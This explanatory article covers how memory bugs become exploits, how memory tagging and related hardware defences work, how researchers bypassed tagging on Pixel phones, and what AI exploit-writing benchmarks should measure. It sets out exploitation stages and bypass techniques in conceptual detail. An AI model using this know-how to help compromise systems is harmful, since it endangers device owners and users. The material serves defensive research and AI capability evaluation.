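# How memory tagging, CHERI and memory-safe languages change what AI exploit tests should measure

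## How does a memory bug become a working exploit?

An exploit is an input or a program that uses a flaw in software to make a computer do what its owner never permitted, such as run a stranger's code or hand over another user's files. Many exploits start from memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2026 survey of defences by Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, traces the problem back to the Morris Worm, which exploited such a bug more than three decades ago. The problem persists because much important software, including browsers and operating systems, is written in C and C++, which leave the programmer to check every boundary and manage every piece of memory by hand.

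Three kinds of defence now act close to the root of memory corruption. Memory tagging is a processor feature that compares a small tag in a pointer with a tag on the memory it points to, and faults if they differ. CHERI is a processor design in which every pointer carries its own bounds and permissions. The normal rules of memory-safe languages such as Rust exclude memory corruption altogether. AI developers and universities have begun to measure how well language models write exploits. How well their results apply to protected machines depends on which of the many parts of an attacker's work these defences remove.

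### Pointers, the heap and a record that outlives its use

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered bytes. A byte's number is its address, and a pointer is a value that holds an address. When a program needs space that it cannot plan for in advance, it asks the allocator, the code that hands out pieces of a region called the heap, and gets back a pointer to a free piece. When the program finishes with the piece, it frees it, and the allocator may give the same bytes to the next request of a similar size. Portland State University's course notes *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations* trace the problem to a decades-old decision to keep code and data in one memory, with no hardware mark to separate instructions from bytes that a user typed in.

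Pointer errors can be spatial or temporal. A spatial error is an out-of-bounds access, as when a program fetches the tenth item from a list of eight and gets whatever lies beyond the list. A temporal error is a use-after-free, where the program frees a piece of memory but keeps using an old pointer to it, called a dangling pointer. Jacobs and colleagues add two more sources of bad accesses. One is type confusion, where a program handles an object of one type as if it were another. The other is reading memory before filling it, which they say accounts for about a tenth of recent zero-days, the flaws that attackers use before a fix exists.

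An invented chat server written in C asks the allocator for a record for each user who logs in. The record has four fields: a display name, a pointer to the text of a status message, a number that is 1 for administrators and 0 for everyone else, and the address of the function to run at logout. The bug is that when a user logs out during a file transfer, the server frees the record but leaves a pointer to it in the list of open transfers. If the allocator then gives the same bytes to an incoming chat message, the transfer code will read that message as the record's four fields. MITRE's *CWE-416*, the entry for use-after-free in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes this situation, in which the old pointer refers to a location inside memory that now belongs to other code.

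### From the bug to control of the program

**Finding the bug** requires a way to run the faulty code. An attacker may read the source or fuzz the program, which means feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. If the vendor has published a fix, it points to the fault. A use-after-free can easily go unnoticed because the freed bytes often still hold their old contents, so testers compile programs with checking tools that report the bad access as it happens.

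The attacker must then **judge whether the bug is exploitable**. A proof of concept (an input that triggers the bug) shows only that an attacker can reach the bug, not that the bug can do harm, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a post by researchers at the AI developer Anthropic. For the chat server, the useful questions are who controls the bytes that land in the freed space, how much time passes before the server uses the old pointer, and whether it reads or writes there. The answers favour the attacker, who writes the chat message and chooses its length. The absence of a crash is also weak evidence that a bug is harmless. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, a test of AI models on flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser, found that bugs in V8's just-in-time compiler rarely cause crashes, because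 the compiler generates wrong code instead of making an immediate bad memory access.

The attacker next **arranges memory** so that chosen bytes are in the right place at the right time. A use-after-free is of little use until something else fills the freed space. To control what fills it, the attacker needs to know how the allocator behaves and to send ordinary requests, such as logins and messages, that make the server allocate and free blocks of predictable sizes. On a busy server, another user's message may fill the space first. Reliability matters because, as Cheng and colleagues note, an attacker may have only one attempt.

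Modern systems place code and data at random addresses, so the attacker also has to **leak an address**. An information leak is any flaw that discloses memory contents the program should keep private. On the chat server, the attacker arranges for the freed space to hold an internal object that contains pointers, then has the server display the "name" of the user in the interrupted transfer, and the server sends out the raw bytes of an address. *SoK*, an influential 2013 survey by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, argues that any memory error can serve as a leak. It lists six published exploits that defeated both randomised addresses and non-executable memory, all of which used a leak. Five of the six targets ran scripts supplied by the attacker, as web browsers do, so a script could read the leaked address and finish the exploit on the victim's machine.

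Now the attacker can **build a primitive**, a reusable power gained from a bug, such as reading or writing memory at a chosen address. Knowing real addresses, the attacker fills the freed space with a message laid out like a user record, with its status pointer set to a chosen address. A request to show the status now reads from that address, and a request to edit the status writes to it. The attacker no longer depends on the quirks of the original bug and can use the server's own features as a general tool. Szekeres and colleagues model this as a loop, in which one memory error corrupts a pointer and the corrupted pointer causes the next error. Jacobs and colleagues conclude, as many designers of defences had not, that a bug that only reads memory can lead to nearly the same result as one that writes, because the program acts on whatever it has read.

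Finally, the attacker defeats the remaining mitigations and gains code execution or privilege. On the chat server, the classic way to gain code execution is to overwrite the address of the logout function, so that the server jumps to code the attacker chose and runs it with all the server's permissions.

### Why the older defences added steps

A mitigation is a defence that leaves the bug in place but makes it harder to exploit. The sequence above is long mainly because of mitigations, each of which was a response to the easiest attack at the time. Early attackers sent machine code as input and overwrote the address to which a function would return, so that the processor ran the input. Stack canaries put a secret value in front of the return address so that the program could detect an overflow that changed the value, and attackers turned to bugs that write directly to one location and miss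 the canary. Non-executable memory then stopped the processor from running anything stored as data, and attackers responded by chaining together fragments of code that the program already contained. Address randomisation (ASLR) hid the location of those fragments, so attackers needed to leak an address first. Control-flow checks compare the destination of a jump with a list of permitted ones, which leaves attackers to misuse whole existing functions or the program's data. Sandboxes confine a program after an attacker has taken it over, so the attacker usually needs a second flaw to get out. V8 has its own sandbox inside the browser's. According to *ExploitGym* (2026), another test of AI exploit skills, V8 replaces raw pointers on its heap with bounded entries in a table, so a corrupted object does not directly give an attacker the rest of memory.

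None of this repaired the bugs, largely because enforcing memory safety slowed programs too much. Szekeres and colleagues observed that defences which slow programs by more than roughly 10% are seldom widely adopted, while SoftBound, which checked the bounds of every pointer in software, slowed them by 67% on average. According to Szekeres and colleagues, full memory safety would stop every memory-corruption exploit in its first two steps. They compared only software defences because they considered new hardware features unrealistic. Arm has since added memory tagging to its processor architecture.

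### Attacks that skip part of the sequence

Control-flow checks guard how a program moves from one instruction to the next, but not the data on which it bases its decisions. A data-only attack changes that data, such as a privilege setting, without diverting the program's flow of execution. On the chat server, the attack takes one line, which puts a 1 where the old pointer will find the administrator field. The attacker needs no code address and no fragments to chain, and control-flow checks do not detect the attack because the server runs exactly the instructions its programmers wrote. In this easy case the attacker does not even need the leak or the general read and write primitive, since their message already sits on top of the field. Where the valuable data lies elsewhere in memory, the attacker still needs a write primitive and usually a leak to locate the target.

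Most specialists thought data-only attacks were rare when Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005) tested them in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*. They built such attacks on real file-transfer, remote-login and web servers and found each as severe as the conventional attack on the same bug. The useful targets were configuration settings, user identities, input that the program had already checked, and the yes-or-no values behind access decisions. They chose open-source servers with well-documented flaws, so the study shows that the attacks are possible but doesn't measure how many bugs allow them. They explained that attackers had rarely used the method because the conventional attack is easier and requires little knowledge of the particular program, whereas a data-only attack requires knowing what each variable means. They predicted that attackers would turn to data once defences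 blocked the conventional attack. Chong (2025), in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, reports that data-only attacks are Turing-complete, which means that corrupted data alone can in principle make a program perform any computation.

A logic bug skips far more of these steps. It is a flaw in what a program is designed to permit, and an attacker can exploit it without corrupting memory. For example, the chat server might let anyone who knows a username reset that user's password. The attacker doesn't need to arrange memory, leak an address or build a primitive, so canaries, randomised addresses and control-flow checks don't stop the attack, though a sandbox can still limit the damage. The difficulty is instead in finding the flaw and judging whether the program's behaviour is wrong. MITRE's *Business Logic Errors* lists such flaws as hard to find automatically because exploiting them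 typically involves legitimate use of the application's functions. The password reset doesn't cause a crash, so only someone who knows what the server should refuse will notice it.

### Why AI evaluators grade the steps separately

These steps take different skills, such as reading a patch to find a bug, predicting what an allocator will do, and working out which variable in a server decides who is an administrator. A test that records only success or failure cannot show which skill the AI lacked, and a test that counts a crash as success misses most of the work, which comes after the crash. Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* therefore grades 16 separate achievements, from reaching the buggy code to running code of the attacker's choice.

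Separate grades also help predict how models will perform against a new defence. The chance of a complete exploit is the chance of building a primitive times the chance of finishing once it exists. Suppose one model builds a primitive for 90% of bugs and finishes a third of the time, while another builds one for 30% and always finishes. Both score 30%. If a new defence blocks the usual way of finishing, and both models succeed 20% of the time with the alternative, the first model drops to 18% and the second to 6%. The separate grades would have revealed most of this difference, which the 30% totals hid. The 20% success rate still has to be measured with the new defence switched on.

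An exploit score earned against one set of defences may not carry over when the defences change. Jacobs and colleagues found a comparable effect on the defences themselves. They modelled 40 defences as obstacles on a map of attack steps, then removed non-executable memory and read-only code, which today's graphics processors lack. Every defence aimed at control-flow hijacking became fragile, although those defences had not changed, while the ones that prevent the initial memory error held.

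Exploit tests differ in which mitigations they leave on. Cheng and colleagues report that the baseline runs of *ExploitGym* had mitigations switched off, while *ExploitBench* kept the V8 sandbox on. Lee and Brumley object that disabling deployed mitigations changes "the capability being measured", but runs without mitigations still show whether a model can turn a bug into control at all. *ExploitGym* lets testers switch canaries, address randomisation, the V8 sandbox and a Linux kernel setting on or off one at a time to measure how much each hinders a model, but it has no switch for memory tagging.

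## What does memory tagging stop?

Most of the mitigations that *ExploitGym* can switch on and off hinder the attacker after a bug has done some damage. Memory tagging acts earlier, on the bad memory access itself. On the chat server, it would take effect as soon as the transfer code followed its dangling pointer, before the attacker had leaked an address or built a primitive. Arm, whose processor architecture most phones use, introduced its Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in 2018, and Google's Pixel 8 offered it in 2023.

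### Tags on memory and tags in pointers

MTE divides memory into 16-byte granules and keeps a 4-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15, for each one. Each pointer also carries a tag, in bits 56 to 59. Those bits are free because addresses don't need all 64 bits of a pointer, and the processor ignores the top byte when it works out an address. On every read or write to tagged memory, the processor compares the two tags and raises a fault if they differ.

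*Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (Kaushik, Madhav and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the chip maker Ampere, describes how memory is usually tagged. When a program asks for memory, the allocator picks a tag, writes it on every granule of the block it hands out, and returns a pointer containing the same tag. An existing program usually only needs to be linked with an allocator that supports tagging.

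When the program frees the piece of memory, its old tag must be removed. *Color My World*, a 2022 study of how to assign tags, describes an allocator that clears the tags as it frees memory and draws new ones at random for the next owner. Suppose the departed chat user's record had tag 9, and the list of open transfers still holds a pointer with that tag. The allocator gives the same bytes to the attacker's message and tags them 3. When the transfer code follows the old pointer, the processor finds that the tags don't match and faults. Although the message is in the right place, the attacker gains nothing unless the allocator happened to draw 9 again.

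Memory tagging stores four bits of tag for every 128 bits of memory. This 3.125% overhead comes to 256 MB on a phone with 8 GB of memory and 32 GB on a server with a terabyte. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (Noh, Wang et al., 2026) reports that Arm's reference design reserves this space up front. On the Pixel 8, the owner first has to tell the bootloader, the code that starts the phone, to set the memory aside (Brand, 2023). Ampere's server chip avoids this overhead by keeping tags in bits that server memory already has for error correction, though Ampere had to rework the memory controller so that the remaining bits could still correct errors well enough.

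### Which bad accesses the check catches

Kaushik and colleagues give the example of two adjacent pieces of memory, the first with tag 4 and the second with tag 1. If a program using a pointer with tag 4 writes past the end of the first piece, the processor faults at the first byte of the second because the tags don't match. An overflow that runs on byte by byte has to cross the neighbour before it reaches anything else. If the allocator never gives neighbours the same tag, the processor therefore catches every such overflow that reaches a neighbour.

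This guarantee reduces the choice of tags. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Arm Memory Tagging Extension*, Google's documentation for phone makers, Android's allocator gives neighbouring allocations different tags by default, which leaves only eight of the 16 tag values available for any one location. If the allocator draws evenly from those eight, a dangling pointer has a 1 in 8 chance of matching. The other setting draws every tag independently and catches about 93% of both spatial and temporal errors, but an overflow into a neighbour then has a 1 in 16 chance of going undetected.

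An attacker who controls the list index a program uses may be able to cause an out-of-bounds access that skips the neighbouring allocation and reaches a distant one. The rule that neighbours get different tags doesn't help in that case, and the processor catches the access only if the distant allocation's tag differs from the pointer's.

Memory tagging doesn't catch an overflow that stays inside a granule. A 20-byte request takes up two granules, or 32 bytes, and all 32 carry the same tag, so the program can write 12 bytes too many without a fault. Those extra bytes can't reach another allocation, because two allocations never share a granule. Google's documentation concludes from this that such overflows can't corrupt memory, but two 8-byte fields of the same record can share a granule, and overflowing one can then overwrite the other.

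A larger gap of the same kind exists inside any allocation, because the allocator gives the whole allocation one tag. If the chat server copies an overlong display name into a user's record, the extra bytes overwrite the status pointer and run into the administrator number. Tagging doesn't stop this because all of that memory has the correct tag, and the overwrite is enough for a data-only attack.

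Kaushik and colleagues cite a Microsoft breakdown of the memory-safety flaws reported in its own products. About 13% were overflows into an adjacent heap allocation, which tagging can stop every time. Another 26% were use-after-free bugs, and 27% were heap accesses beyond the adjacent allocation. Tagging reduces the chance of a successful attack on these two groups to about 6% if the allocator uses all the tag bits. About a third of the flaws fell outside all three groups.

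### The odds of guessing a tag

*TikTag*, a 2024 paper on bypassing MTE, contrasts two ways to assign tags. An allocator can give each allocation a fixed, publicly known tag, which reliably separates one region from another, but then the attacker knows which tag to present. It can instead choose tags at random, so the attacker has to guess. Android, Chrome and the Linux kernel all use random tags.

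With 16 equally likely tag values, a bad access has the right tag with probability 1/16, or 6.25%. An exploit that has to pass two independent checks gets through with probability 1/16 × 1/16 = 1/256, about 0.4%. Repeated checks of the same pointer and memory are not independent, though. Once the dangling pointer's tag matches the tag on the attacker's message, every later use of that pointer on that message also succeeds, because neither tag has changed. The attacker has to guess again only when moving to another piece of memory, for example by aiming the forged status pointer at an allocation whose tag they don't know. If they have already leaked a genuine pointer to that allocation, they don't need to guess, since the pointer contains the tag. Noh and colleagues describe tag secrecy as a condition of the defence, and attackers have published ways to break that secrecy.

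Retries change the picture. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (15/16)ⁿ, which passes one half at the eleventh attempt:

1 − (15/16)¹¹ ≈ 0.51

On average the attacker needs 16 attempts, 15 of which end in a crash. If each attempt has to pass two independent checks, the attacker needs 178 attempts for a 50% chance of success.

This calculation assumes that the service restarts after every crash, that the allocator draws fresh random tags each time, and that nobody notices the crashes. The first assumption fits many servers, which restart automatically, better than phones, where a crash in the kernel (the core of the operating system) restarts the whole device. If the tags are the same after every restart, the odds can move either way. An attacker who can choose the tag in a forged pointer is sure to succeed within 16 attempts by trying every value, while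 an attacker stuck with one dangling pointer could repeat the same attack forever and never succeed.

The third assumption is the weakest, and Noh and colleagues base their case for MTE on that weakness. They imagine spyware such as NSO's Pegasus repeatedly crashing the app it was meant to compromise silently. The crashes would alert the victim, and the developer could use the crash reports to find the bug. Since a high-end exploit can cost millions of dollars, sellers depend on using it many times, and one that usually crashes its target and reveals the bug it uses is worth far less. Cheng and colleagues' remark that an attacker may have only one attempt is especially relevant to spyware, because under MTE an exploit that otherwise works every time would work one time in 16.

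According to the Android Open Source Project, the kernel by default writes a report when it hits a tag fault, then stops checking tags. This suits developers looking for bugs, but anyone relying on kernel tagging as a defence has to choose the setting that halts the kernel.

### Stopping the access, or noticing it later

MTE has three modes for handling a mismatch. In synchronous mode, the processor faults before the read or write completes, and the operating system normally kills the program. In asynchronous mode, the access goes ahead and the processor sets a flag. The operating system checks the flag the next time the program enters the kernel, for instance to send data over a network, and kills the program then. Asymmetric mode checks reads synchronously and writes asynchronously.

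Researchers disagree about how much the delay matters. In *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, Apple's security engineers reject asynchronous checking because it leaves a window in which an attacker can race the operating system. Noh and colleagues are less critical of it because a program generally has to go through the kernel to affect anything outside itself, so the kernel usually finds the flag before the damage spreads, with exceptions for side channels (indirect signals such as timing) and memory shared with another program. The leak on the chat server would probably fail even in asynchronous mode, because sending the stolen bytes requires a call to the kernel. Noh and colleagues are more critical of the asymmetric compromise, since memory corruption generally comes from writes. Kaushik and colleagues consider synchronous checking essential on cloud servers, where many customers share one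 machine and a break-in by one could expose the others.

Asynchronous mode exists because synchronous checks can be slow. Noh and colleagues ran SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of processor benchmarks, on the Pixel 8. On the phone's fastest core, synchronous checking slowed the programs by 56% on average and asynchronous checking by 8%. One program took 6.64 times as long with synchronous checks, which they traced to a design decision that makes the core process writes one after another. Those figures explain why Google's documentation recommends asynchronous checking in production. Szekeres and colleagues observed that defences seldom spread if they slow programs by more than about 10%, and synchronous tagging on that core is far above that level.

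Other chips do much better. The same benchmarks slowed by 10% on AmpereOne with synchronous checks. On a newer benchmark set, the average slowdown was 3% for AmpereOne and 2% for Apple's M5, although the M5 result is preliminary and one compiler test on that chip ran 29% slower. Ampere's own engineers report a single-digit percentage slowdown on datacentre workloads, which holds for most programs but not all. Noh and colleagues saw some runs of the data store Memcached slow by up to 40%, partly because the Linux kernel incurred tagging overhead on its own memory as well, and they worked with Ampere on a fix. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) also found that tagging slows database reads only a little but slows writes more. The slowdown from tagging is becoming acceptable, but it still depends heavily on the chip and on how much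 a program writes.

### What Apple added

The original MTE does not check accesses to untagged memory, such as global variables, which a program keeps outside the heap. If the chat server kept its main settings in global variables, a corrupted heap pointer could reach them unchecked. Enhanced MTE (EMTE), which Apple developed with Arm and Arm released in 2022, closes this route. According to Apple, any access from a tagged region to untagged memory must now use that region's tag, so an attacker with an out-of-bounds heap bug can no longer evade tagging by targeting global data.

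Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), which Apple shipped with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, uses EMTE as a second defence behind allocators that sort memory by type. Apple had already introduced these allocators in the kernel with iOS 15 and in ordinary programs with iOS 17. They keep objects of different types in separate groups of memory pages, called buckets. This alone disrupts the attack on the chat server, because a user record and a chat message would go into separate buckets, so the attacker's message would not normally land where the record used to be.

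The allocator can separate buckets only in whole pages, which are 16 KB on an iPhone. Within a bucket, small objects of similar type still sit side by side, and one user's record can still take the place of another's after it is freed. Apple uses EMTE for these small allocations, always in synchronous mode. Neighbours get different tags and memory gets a new tag on reuse, so an attacker trying to confuse one user's record with another's must also get past the tag check. Limiting the checks to small allocations also reduces their overhead, and Apple says it designed the chip around the number of checks it expected.

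All of this depends on keeping the tags secret. Processors run ahead by guessing what a program will do next, and although they discard wrong guesses, the guesses can leave traces in timing that disclose data. Apple lists three precautions against such leaks and against attackers predicting tags. First, tag values don't influence what the processor does when it runs ahead. Second, the system frequently reseeds the generator that chooses tags, to make its output harder to predict. The third precaution concerns Spectre variant 1, in which an attacker exploits wrong guesses at a program's branches to read memory, including tags. Apple claims only to have limited the reach of these leaks, so that an attacker would typically need at least 25 suitable code sequences to make an exploit more than 95% likely to work, unless one of the sequences is related to the bug itself.

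### Apple's own attacks on the design

From 2020 to 2025, Apple's offensive research team, which attacks the company's own products, tried to break MIE, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype chips. The team took exploit chains that attackers had used against Apple's systems and tried to rebuild them to work with MIE in place. Each chain was a series of exploits leading from a first foothold towards control of the device. Because attackers would adapt, the team also picked newer bugs it thought most likely to survive MIE and listed every way it could find to exploit each one.

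Apple reports that the team could not rebuild any of the chains. Swapping in a different bug, which normally repairs a broken chain, did not help, because MIE had blocked too many of the steps that depended on the bugs. Apple's chart of six real chains shows where the type-separating allocators, EMTE or both stopped each one, typically early, when the attacker could still do very little. The few memory errors that remained usable were too unreliable to build on. Apple acknowledges that overflows inside a single allocation are still possible, as they are with plain MTE, but calls them extremely rare and gives no figure.

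This is Apple's account of its own product. Apple chose the chains and the bugs, and does not say how many chains it tried in total, what the individual bugs were, or how much effort it spent on each. But its team knew the design from the inside and had prototypes years before anyone else, so its failure is stronger evidence than an outsider's failure in the same time would be. It is still the result of one team with an interest in the outcome. A later section describes an outside check, an AI-assisted exploit on the M5.

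### Which products ship tagging, and whether it is on

Memory tagging protects only software that uses it, even on a chip that supports it. For example, Apple's *Operating system integrity* says that Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) is available on A19 and M5 processors or later and is always on for key targets, including the kernel. According to Apple's launch post, it also covers more than 70 other system processes. Developers of other apps have to opt in.

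Google has had the hardware for longer but used it less. The Pixel 8 supported MTE in October 2023, but *Pixel 11 doesn't yet meet the GrapheneOS security standards*, a statement from the developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, says that Google's Pixel software never turned it on by default. This seems to conflict with Google's documentation, which lists Bluetooth, networking and other critical parts of Android 12 as using asynchronous tagging. But those settings probably take effect only on devices that start up with MTE enabled, and Android Developers' *Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE)* says that some devices leave it off and offer it to developers as an experimental option.

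Android users can get some memory tagging by turning on Advanced Protection, an optional security setting. Google's *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android* says that the setting turns on MTE for supported apps and may slow the phone. Tagging under Advanced Protection covers only a small part of the system (Keverenge, 2026, *Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support*). GrapheneOS applies tagging by default to the whole kernel and nearly every core process, but because of compatibility problems it lets users decide whether to turn it on for most apps they install themselves.

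The Pixel 11 shows how easily a phone line can lose MTE. Google launched the phone in August 2026 without working MTE, and the GrapheneOS developers at first concluded that the hardware was almost certainly missing. By September they had found that it was present but switched off. Android Authority's *The Pixel 11 may not be a lost cause for GrapheneOS* (2026) reported their suspicion that Google had removed much of the circuitry that makes tag checks fast, perhaps to save money. Google's December update enabled MTE on the phone, but GrapheneOS had still not given a release date for its Pixel 11 version.

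MTE support on other Android phones is further behind or less clear. GrapheneOS lists Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 among the chips with MTE. Android Authority's *This useful Pixel memory safety feature could come to Samsung phones* reports that text in an app points to an optional MTE switch in One UI 9, Samsung's version of Android, with a warning that it would slightly reduce performance.

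Ampere's AmpereOne, launched in 2024, was the first datacentre processor with MTE. Customers on a shared cloud machine run their own software, so each would decide whether to use MTE. In January 2026, Noh and colleagues still listed the cloud providers' own Arm chips among future MTE implementations.

Most PCs and many servers use Intel and AMD's x86 architecture, which has no equivalent on sale. Evangelista's *ChkTag*, Intel's announcement of a joint plan with AMD, describes new instructions for detecting overflows and use-after-free bugs in applications, kernels and the firmware that starts a computer. Programmers would choose which memory accesses to check, and the system could often set aside memory for tags as needed, instead of reserving a fixed share at the start as Arm's reference design does. The announcement names no processor or date. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Intel celebrate first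 anniversary of x86 alliance* says only that upcoming processors will support the instructions, and Phoronix has since reported that Intel is preparing Linux for them.

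## How has memory tagging been bypassed?

Memory tagging stops an exploit only if attackers can't learn the tags, the processor checks every access, a mismatch halts the program at once, and the bug produces a mismatch. Researchers have published ways around all four conditions, mostly using Google's Pixel 8.

Brand (2023), of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, tested MTE on pre-production hardware in the series *MTE As Implemented*. He divides bypasses into two kinds. In a known-tag bypass, the attacker learns the right tag and uses it for the bad access. In an unknown-tag bypass, the access has the wrong tag but the attacker escapes the consequences. Attacks that reach memory without any tag check fit neither kind well, but they have produced complete exploits of real bugs on phones.

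### How a tag leaks without a crash

An attacker who guesses a tag wrongly normally crashes the program. Speculative execution, in which the processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed, lets an attacker guess without that risk. If the instructions turn out not to be needed, the processor discards their results, along with any fault they would have caused. But the discarded instructions can still change the cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and a program can detect the change by timing a later read.

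The discarded work could include an access with a guessed tag. If the processor behaves even slightly differently after a match than after a mismatch, the cache ends up in a different state, and an attacker can tell from the timing whether the guess was right. There are only 16 values to try, and a wrong guess leaves no crash report. An attacker running a program on the chat server's machine might use this to check whether the dangling pointer's tag matched the tag on their message. If it didn't, they would make the server free the message and allocate another with a new tag, then check again. They would trigger the bug only after finding a match, so an exploit that would otherwise work one time in 16 would work nearly every time.

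Brand looked for such a leak and did not find one. He measured how far each type of core executed speculatively after a matching and a mismatching tag check, and the two curves were practically identical. He still expected attackers to learn tags through an older method, using ordinary Spectre attacks to read whole pointers, including their tags, from memory.

Gorter, Kroes and colleagues at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam then found the leak that Brand had missed, as they describe in *Sticky Tags*. They ran test code on a Samsung Galaxy S22 and a Pixel 8 Pro. The data they were watching for always reached the cache when the tags matched, but sometimes did not when the tags differed. On the Samsung phone, a single failed check lowered the rate by only 0.2 percentage points, or about one miss in 500 tries, but further failed checks widened the gap. The Pixel showed no difference until at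 least two checks had failed.

*TikTag* reports leaks on two types of core in the Pixel 8. On the fastest core, a failed check made the processor do less work in advance, such as fetching data likely to be needed. On the mid-sized cores, a failed check could stop a freshly written value from passing straight to the next read. Gorter and colleagues suspect that failed checks cause the leaks by clogging the memory system, while the *TikTag* researchers think the processor is designed to cut back on advance work when a fault suggests a wrongly guessed branch, an optimisation described in an Arm patent. The *TikTag* team's fuzzer found leaking code patterns within one to two hours, without prior information about them.

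The team then built complete bypasses on Pixel 8 phones and ran each 100 times. Chromium is the open-source browser that Google bases Chrome on.

| Target | Task | Successes in 100 runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 running alone | Leak one tag | 100 | 3.0 s |
| V8 running alone | Exploit an overflow, neighbours may share a tag | 98 | 13.5 s |
| V8 running alone | Exploit a use-after-free, 16 possible tags | 97 | 10.7 s |
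| V8 running alone | Exploit a use-after-free, 8 possible tags | 98 | 6.1 s |
| Chromium | Leak one tag | 95 | 2.5 s |
| Chromium | Exploit an overflow | 97 | 16.1 s |
| Chromium | Exploit a use-after-free | 95 | 21.9 s |
| Linux kernel, altered function | Leak one tag | 100 | 3.4 s |
| Linux kernel, altered function | Exploit a use-after-free | 97 | 6.9 s |

The V8 results show that Android's rule of giving neighbouring allocations different tags makes use-after-free attacks faster. With the rule on, an overflow into the neighbouring allocation always fails, even if the attacker knows every tag, so the team left that test out. But the rule also leaves fewer tags to choose from, so a new allocation is more likely to match a dangling pointer's tag, and the use-after-free attack took about 40% less time.

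These are best-case figures. The researchers added the browser bugs themselves and gave their scripts special functions for arranging memory. In Chromium, they also cleared the cache with a direct processor instruction because the usual script-based method did not work. The kernel result depended on removing an early return, a change they call unrealistic, and they found no measurable difference at other promising places in the kernel. The paper shows that the hardware leaks tags and that a leaked tag is enough to defeat tagging, but it does not show that an attacker could do this to an unmodified kernel.

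The *TikTag* team told Arm about the problem in November 2023, and Arm disclosed it publicly in December. VUSec, the Amsterdam group behind *Sticky Tags*, says Arm also passed the group's findings to affected chip makers and published guidance. Google's Chrome team acknowledged the *TikTag* issue but decided not to fix it, because the V8 sandbox is not meant to keep memory contents or tags secret and Chrome did not turn on its tagging defence by default. The Android team called it a hardware flaw of the Pixel 8, paid a bounty and decided to address it in Android's tagging software. Software can use barriers in the code to stop the processor running ahead, but the *TikTag* researchers doubt that the slowdown would be acceptable in a browser. Apple cites both papers as examples of the leak that it designed its own chips to prevent.

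Gorter and colleagues responded with an allocator that doesn't rely on secret tags. It groups objects by size and assigns tags in a fixed, public order, so an object never shares a tag with any of its 15 nearest neighbours on either side. An overflow from a 16-byte object would have to jump more than 240 bytes to reach memory with a matching tag. The tags stay in place when memory is reused, which avoids the work of retagging. On the Pixel 8 Pro, the design slowed the older SPEC benchmarks by 4%, compared with 20.2% for random tagging of the heap and the stack, where functions keep their temporary data. It also fully stopped seven of eight known overflow bugs. But it doesn't stop use-after-free, because a freed slot keeps its old tag.

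Leaking tags this way requires knowledge of a particular processor's internal workings (its microarchitecture) and patience with noisy measurements. Brand notes that this work may be needed only once per target. He considers a known-tag bypass trivial for an attacker whose script runs in Chrome, and expects attackers to reuse it from one bug to the next. He thinks it is probably impossible in most cases for a remote attacker who sends messages to a phone, because that attacker can't run the timing code.

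### Accesses that skip the check

Before EMTE, a corrupted heap pointer could access untagged global variables without a tag check. Brand describes how this could help an attacker on Android, which starts apps and many services as copies of one parent process, so untagged data tends to sit at the same addresses in each. An attacker in one process could therefore forge a valid pointer for use in another without guessing a tag.

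The Linux kernel has a wider gap because, as Brand notes, it does not check pointers that carry one particular tag value out of the 16. The kernel needs this exception because it often has to build a pointer from a physical address without a record of the right tag. An attacker who can forge a kernel pointer can use the same value to reach any address. EMTE addresses a different problem, accesses that go from tagged to untagged memory.

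GitHub's *Gaining kernel code execution on an MTE-enabled Pixel 8* (2024) describes an attack in which no tag check takes place. A kernel manages memory in pages and keeps page tables, which translate the addresses that programs use into physical locations. The graphics processor (GPU) has its own page tables, which a kernel driver maintains. The driver for Arm's Mali GPUs could lose track of which pages it had connected to the GPU, and when it later freed some of them, the GPU still had access. Once the system reused those pages, the GPU could read and change their new contents, which could let an ordinary Android app take over the kernel.

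The researcher did nothing special to bypass MTE, and the exploit worked the same with kernel tagging turned on. The GPU used physical addresses, so the exploit never used a pointer with a wrong tag. GitHub classes the flaw as a logic bug and notes that some code in every system has to handle physical addresses directly. The flaw affected newer Mali GPUs, including those in the Pixel 7 and Pixel 8. Arm released a fixed driver in December 2023, and Android included the fix in March 2024.

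A second Mali bug showed that the bypass did not depend on access through the GPU. In GitHub's *Bypassing MTE with CVE-2025-0072* (2025), the same researcher made the driver free pages that an app could still access through its own memory mappings, and again took control of the kernel on a Pixel 8 with kernel tagging on. He at first attributed the lack of a fault to the driver's private pool of pages, which never went back to the kernel's tagging allocator. But when he returned a page to that allocator, the processor still raised no fault. He tentatively suggests that the driver had written the page straight into the app's page table, so the app could use it without the kernel following a tagged pointer. Apps access memory through such mappings far more often than through the GPU. The bug affected the Pixel 7, 8 and 9 series, and Arm and Android fixed it in May 2025.

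*AI Accelerated Exploiting*, a 2025 conference talk by Pan and Jheng of the security firm STAR Labs, presented a compromise of an MTE-enabled Pixel through its digital signal processor. Brand had warned in 2023 that attackers were already using bugs in secondary processors to get around kernel defences, and that these processors often have weaker protection themselves.

Each fix removed one bug, but attackers could still go through physical pages if another driver has a counting error. These attacks require detailed knowledge of an operating system, including its drivers, page tables and page allocation, but no timing skills. The attacker must also already have an app on the phone.

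### When the fault arrives late

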